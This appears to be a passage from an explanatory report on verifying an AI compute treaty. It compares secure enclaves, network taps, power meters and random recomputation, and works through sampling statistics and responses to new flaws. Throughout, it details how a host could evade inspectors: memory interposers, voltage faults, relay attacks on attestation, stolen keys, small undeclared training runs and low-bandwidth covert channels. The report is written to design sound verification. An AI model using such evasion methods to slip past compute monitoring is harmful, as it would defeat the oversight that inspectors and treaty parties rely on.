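| **Attacks from the host's own software** | Broken many times | Separate processor, but the 4758's commands leaked keys | Separate processor; firmware and workload checks could fail | Very little code to attack |
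| **Memory interposers** | Work on current servers | Blocked by the enclosure | Blocked while the enclosure holds | Possible unless both sides guard the device |
| **Voltage faults** | Broken on Intel and AMD | Filters and sensors | Detectors and repeated calculations planned | Possible unless both sides guard the device |
| **Backdoor from the factory** | Very hard for outsiders to find | Very hard for outsiders to find | Joint oversight and random destructive tests | Inspectors can check every transistor |
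| **Auditability** | Some firmware published, chip designs secret | Few public details | Public design, but inspectors must check the chips | Nearly complete |
| **Whom inspectors must trust** | The chipmaker and its key holders | The manufacturer and the certifier | The people who review the design, watch the factory and list the keys | The people who guard the device |
| **Can it monitor a large AI model?** | Yes | No | Yes, if the design works | No |

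### What could be ready in time

New hardware would also take years to deploy. *Technical Options* estimates that building a guarantee processor into all leading AI chips, and waiting for those chips to replace older ones, would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers started work. It called for the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEG as needing research and development.

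Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, described an earlier proof-of-concept prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They said it was not meant to satisfy all the security requirements.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. *Technical Options* estimates that a full development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, less than the GPUs for one large data centre. The quickest part would be a tamper-evident enclosure for existing servers, which would take 2 to 10 person-years and be ready for use within one to three years. Designing an open guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40 person-years.

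In the meantime, inspectors could put commercial servers in such enclosures and continue to use their attestation reports. The host would then find it much harder to add an interposer or attach wires to a voltage regulator unnoticed. However, it would still run the hypervisor and could still use software attacks, and it might have copied the keys before the inspectors sealed the enclosures. Treaty parties could reduce that last risk by buying new servers and keeping them under joint guard from the factory on.

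## Designing verification that survives broken enclaves

Guarding and sealing today's servers would make attacks harder, but inspectors should still expect some enclaves to fail during a treaty, perhaps without anyone noticing. A sensible requirement is that no single stolen key or broken chip should be enough to hide a violation. Cankaya calls for much the same thing in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, and gives enclaves as a prominent example of the problem because they require trust in a supply chain that rival states are unlikely to share.

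As with purpose-built hardware, the system only has to make secret cheating too risky. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a state values a secret lead in AI at 10 and would lose 40 if caught. Any chance of detection above 25% should deter it. If it values the lead at 100, even certain detection would not deter it, so the penalties matter as much as the technology.

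A host can rehearse its attacks on a copy of the verification system and use only those that work reliably. But if several kinds of evidence cover the same work, it has to defeat all of them every time it cheats.

### Six layers, and where enclaves fit

Baker and colleagues think that each of their six layers, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. Enclaves are central to only one of them:

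| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness | Role of enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Stolen keys, forged measurements, untrusted suppliers | Central |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Parts of the network are hard to tap | Optional: could protect the analysis of recorded data |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, plus recomputed samples of work | Imprecise | Optional: could run the recomputation |
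| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may keep the secret | None, but staff could report an attack on enclaves |
| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Staff may lie well | None, but inspectors could ask who opened a server |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Hard for other parties to check | None, but agencies may learn that the host has found a flaw |

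Where enclaves are optional, a computer that both sides guard could do the same job. Inspectors can also attach simple taps and sensors, built for security, to AI chips they don't trust. But they then have to infer a chip's activity from outside, and manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced components before inspectors could tap all the traffic between AI chips.

The layers that depend on people could be ready soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. A secret project might involve far fewer people, especially if AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect hosts could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems.

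Better software can improve enclaves, but they still depend on the chip. Attestation covers an enclave's starting state but not what happens afterwards. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*. They add a monitor that checks where the program writes data and which code it jumps to, then use these checks to report whether the requested model produced the output. With the monitor, decision trees took 7% longer on average, and small neural networks took a little over twice as long. The monitor could expose an attacker who takes over the approved program, but it relies on Intel's TDX to sign the result and does not cover physical attacks.

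### The MIRI design

Cankaya's design does not require the two sides to trust the same chip. It divides the host's AI servers into groups, which might contain a few hundred AI chips each, and allows each group to communicate with the outside only through a monitored network link. One request to a chatbot would go through these steps:

1. The request enters the group and the answer leaves by the same link. A network tap, which the inspectors trust, copies the traffic and computes a hash of each batch without interpreting the contents.
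2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the host the same signal, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is not leaking its secrets.
3. The host stores the traffic and keeps a record of which work it belongs to.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The host must supply the matching data to an isolated facility inside its own data centre.
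5. At least three separate computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the calculation and test whether the work was allowed. The host trusts one computer, the inspectors another and a third party the third.
6. If the computers agree, a short verdict goes to both sides.

The hashes commit the host to its records, because it cannot practically find different data with the same hash. It therefore cannot rewrite the records after learning which ones the inspectors have picked, and it fails the check if it cannot produce the data. Inspectors can also re-examine old records with better software, so the host would have to anticipate what future tests might find. These protections depend on the hash function being secure. Recording two hashes from unrelated functions would protect the records if someone broke one of them.

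A compromised computer in the isolated facility could not approve a violation alone, because the other computers' results would differ from its own. The design also allows inspectors to run the heavy calculations on AI chips they don't trust. A small trusted computer gives the AI chip the inputs but withholds the host's claimed answer, so a rigged chip could not just repeat it. The trusted computer then compares the chip's result with the claimed answer itself.

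Both sides have to trust the parts that direct the signals, such as fibre splitters and one-way links. These contain no software or digital logic. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

Recomputation is difficult because AI chips round their results, and the order of operations affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. An honest host could therefore fail an exact comparison. Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the order, including the hardware model, the software versions and how the work was split between chips. During normal use, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, and the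 host can log that as a single number.

To verify a training run, Baker and colleagues suggest repeating random segments of it to check whether they produce the claimed result. A host might invent a plausible training history for a model it made another way, so inspectors would need further tests. Chantasantitam and colleagues point to earlier work showing that attackers can subvert such schemes.

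Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware and ideally less than 1%. These are goals, since nobody has built the whole system. One component, which would remove hidden messages from network traffic, does not yet exist in the fixed-function hardware the design calls for. The draft also leaves open how to install the taps securely and power them. Cameras or guards would have to watch the equipment throughout.

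### How many samples are enough

Inspectors may not recognise a falsified chip when they examine it. If p is the falsified share, n the number of chips examined at random, and q the chance that examining a falsified chip reveals it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p × q)ⁿ

Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips have been falsified and inspectors examine 300 at random. They have a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified chip if examination always detects falsification, but only a 78% chance if it does so half the time. In the second case, they would need to examine about 600 chips to get back to 95%.

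This assumes that each examination succeeds or fails independently. But the host may have found a method that the examination can never detect. If there is a 50% chance that it has, the overall chance of catching the host is only about 48%, and examining more chips with the same test barely helps. Inspectors would do better to use a second kind of test on some of the chips.

The formula depends on the share of chips that are falsified, not the total number, so if 1% are falsified, 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. But a host with a million chips may need only 100 of them for its violation. Because that is only 0.01% of the total, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding a falsified chip.

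Cankaya applies the same statistics to zero-knowledge proofs, a possible replacement for the isolated facility. Such proofs let a host show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. One existing system takes about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In Cankaya's example, a host with 200,000 GPUs sets aside 100 of them to make about 11,000 proofs a day. If they all pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. But the host handles 17 billion requests a day, so nearly five million could still have broken them.

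### What one percent of the chips could do

Random checks of declared work can't find work that the host never declared. Even a small share of chips doing undeclared work could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 100 chips out of 10,000 would take about 116 days, and 10,000 chips out of a million would take about 28 hours.

Power meters might not detect this. If each chip draws 1,200 watts, the 100 chips use 120 kilowatts out of 12 megawatts, or 1%. That is too small to detect if inspectors can predict the power needed for the declared work only to within 5%. Meters on each rack would help if the host used 100 chips that it had declared idle, but they would help less if it took 1% of the time on every chip.

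A network tap might miss the secret training run too, because 100 chips would fit inside one of Cankaya's monitored groups. The run could exchange all its data within the group, and the tap would monitor only data entering or leaving it. Cankaya therefore proposes that inspectors also compare the work a group produced with the work its chips should have been able to do. Inspectors could also fill a group's memory with random data, then ask for random pieces of it to confirm that nothing else is stored there. This would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives. Because filling the memory erases its contents, a secret run lasting 116 days would have to move its results out of the group before every check.

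The host might send those results by radio or over the power lines to avoid the tap. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically limit such hidden channels to less than a kilobit per second. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send. A thousand-character answer from a forbidden model would take only eight seconds, so the limit restricts secret training and large-scale use much more than occasional use.

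None of these devices can detect a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. To find such sites, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, and using intelligence and whistleblowers.

### Whether a second vendor helps

Inspectors could require reports from both an Intel and an AMD enclave, for example by repeating a sampled calculation on the other company's machine. This helps only if both reports are required for the same claim. If half of a data centre's servers come from each company and each server's report covers only that server, the host can attack whichever half is easier to break.

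Suppose each enclave fails to stop the host half the time. If the failures are independent, both fail a quarter of the time. If they always happen together, both fail half the time, and the second enclave adds nothing. In general, when each fails with probability r and the correlation between the failures is c, both fail with probability

r² + c × r × (1 − r)

With r at 0.5 and c at 0.5, this is 37.5%.

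The record suggests that vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD enclaves are substantially correlated. TEE.fail and DDRop both affected Intel and AMD, although they forged attestation only on Intel. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a design choice the two companies share, which is to encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The host can also attack each product differently, such as with an interposer on Intel and altered firmware on AMD, and a state that can do one can probably do the other.

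Shared software also makes enclaves from different vendors fail together. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) describes a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves, that affected both its AMD and Intel versions because they used the same method to set up connections. A second processor vendor is still worthwhile, but a power meter or a network tap gives more independent evidence because a stolen attestation key doesn't affect its readings.

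### Which machine is answering

The flaw in Cocos AI also illustrates a more basic problem. An attestation report does not prove that the client is connected to the machine the report describes. Enclave services often combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on encryption keys. In some designs, the server sends its attestation report during the handshake so the client can check the enclave before sending any data.

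*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) used a program that analyses security protocols to test seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. All seven allowed relay attacks, in which a client accepts a report from one machine while communicating with another. The affected products included Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp.

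In Cocos AI, the attestation report covered a short-lived private key but not the connection itself, so anyone who obtained the key could take over the connection from another machine. Sardar and colleagues say such attacks do not require physical access, while Sakurai argues that in well-built versions the key should leak only through a physical attack. This disagreement matters to cloud customers, but a host state has physical access anyway. Inspectors deceived by the attack might send secret test questions straight to the host and receive answers from a model the host chose.

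Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report through the encrypted connection after the handshake. Privasys, another affected company, switched to this method in September 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking that the server's part of the encryption key came from inside the enclave, and blocking outgoing data until that check succeeds. The method works with existing applications.

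These repairs can show that the connection ends in a genuine enclave, but not where that enclave is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to establish the location. It uses the machine's trusted platform module, which can record the software the machine started with. The data-centre operator certifies the module's key. A client then compares the module's record with the processor's attestation report and, if they match, concludes that both came from the same machine in the operator's building. The researchers built a version for Intel TDX on Google Cloud.

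The proposal assumes that the operator will not physically attack its own machines, because a scandal would harm it more than the attack would benefit it. This is reasonable for a large cloud company with many customers, but it fails if the operator is the suspect. A host state could certify a module in a secret building. It could also leave the server in place and attach an interposer, and the proof of the server's location would still be correct.

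In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a list of the unique identifiers in its processors, and a client accepts only reports from those processors. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. Inspectors could take over the organisation's role by visiting each declared server, recording its processor's identifier and signing the list. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, an existing scheme for cloud machines, is closer to what rival states would need, because several organisations jointly keep its register and new entries require a majority vote.

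A signed list would stop a host from using an unlisted processor or a key stolen from one, but not from stealing a listed processor's key or moving the processor after the visit. Response times could give some evidence of location. A server can read its own memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching the same data from another server takes one to two microseconds. Cankaya suggests using this difference to detect substitutions but knows of no demonstration that it works over a data-centre network.

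### False alarms

Every additional test can also flag an honest host as cheating. Suppose inspectors carry out 2,000 audits, and the host is cheating in 100 of them. The audit detects 95% of the cheating but also raises an alarm in 10% of the honest cases. That produces 95 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only a third of the alarms are real. If the inspectors follow up each alarm with an independent test that is equally accurate, about 90 correct alarms and 19 false ones remain, and 83% are real. Independent layers therefore help clear honest hosts as well as catch dishonest ones.

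Cankaya distinguishes three results that should have different consequences. If the host cannot supply data that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the host may have lied about the work or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers in the isolated facility disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the facility and the disagreement needs investigation. The host also has reason to limit such failures, because one of the inspectors' computers could be rigged to cause one and so leak a single bit of secret information. Both sides would need to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

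For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list increasingly serious responses: a request for an explanation, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in one area, a pause in the use of the AI chips concerned, and partial penalties. Cankaya would test the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary errors look like. Otherwise, a host could blame any discrepancy on a malfunction, and nervous inspectors could treat ordinary errors as violations.

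### When researchers publish a new flaw

The parties should also agree in advance on what happens when a new flaw becomes public. The flaw alone doesn't show that the host has cheated, but reports from the affected machines lose much of their value at once. A reasonable plan would be:

1. Inspectors use their register to find the affected machines and stop relying on their reports. They keep their own list of rejected machines, because vendors can take months to update theirs.
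2. Before installing any fix, the host commits to hashes of its firmware, settings and logs. Otherwise, the update could erase traces of an attack.
3. Inspectors recompute more samples and visit more often. They need spare staff and computers for this, since a flaw could affect thousands of servers on the same day.
4. The host installs the fix, and only then do the inspectors replace the keys that their programs use. If they replaced the keys first, the host could steal the new ones too.
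5. Inspectors recheck work from before the flaw became public, going back to the start of the treaty if necessary, because the host may have known about the flaw for years.

The last step is possible only if inspectors have collected other evidence from the beginning, because they need something to compare with the broken enclaves' signed reports. If they hold hashes of the network traffic from taps, they can ask for random pieces of the old traffic and repeat the work. About 3,000 checks without a problem would give them 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the recorded work was false, whether the records covered a month or three years.

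Some flaws, such as those in boot ROMs or in the memory encryption of existing processors, cannot be fixed. If one were found, the parties would have to replace the chips, guard them continuously or do without their reports. Replacement could be very expensive if the flaw were in the AI chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion. A treaty that could not function without enclaves would therefore put great pressure on inspectors to keep accepting reports they no longer believed.

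The older records would also help honest hosts. A host that had never exploited a newly published flaw would find it very hard to prove this from its enclaves, but it could open its past work to random checks.
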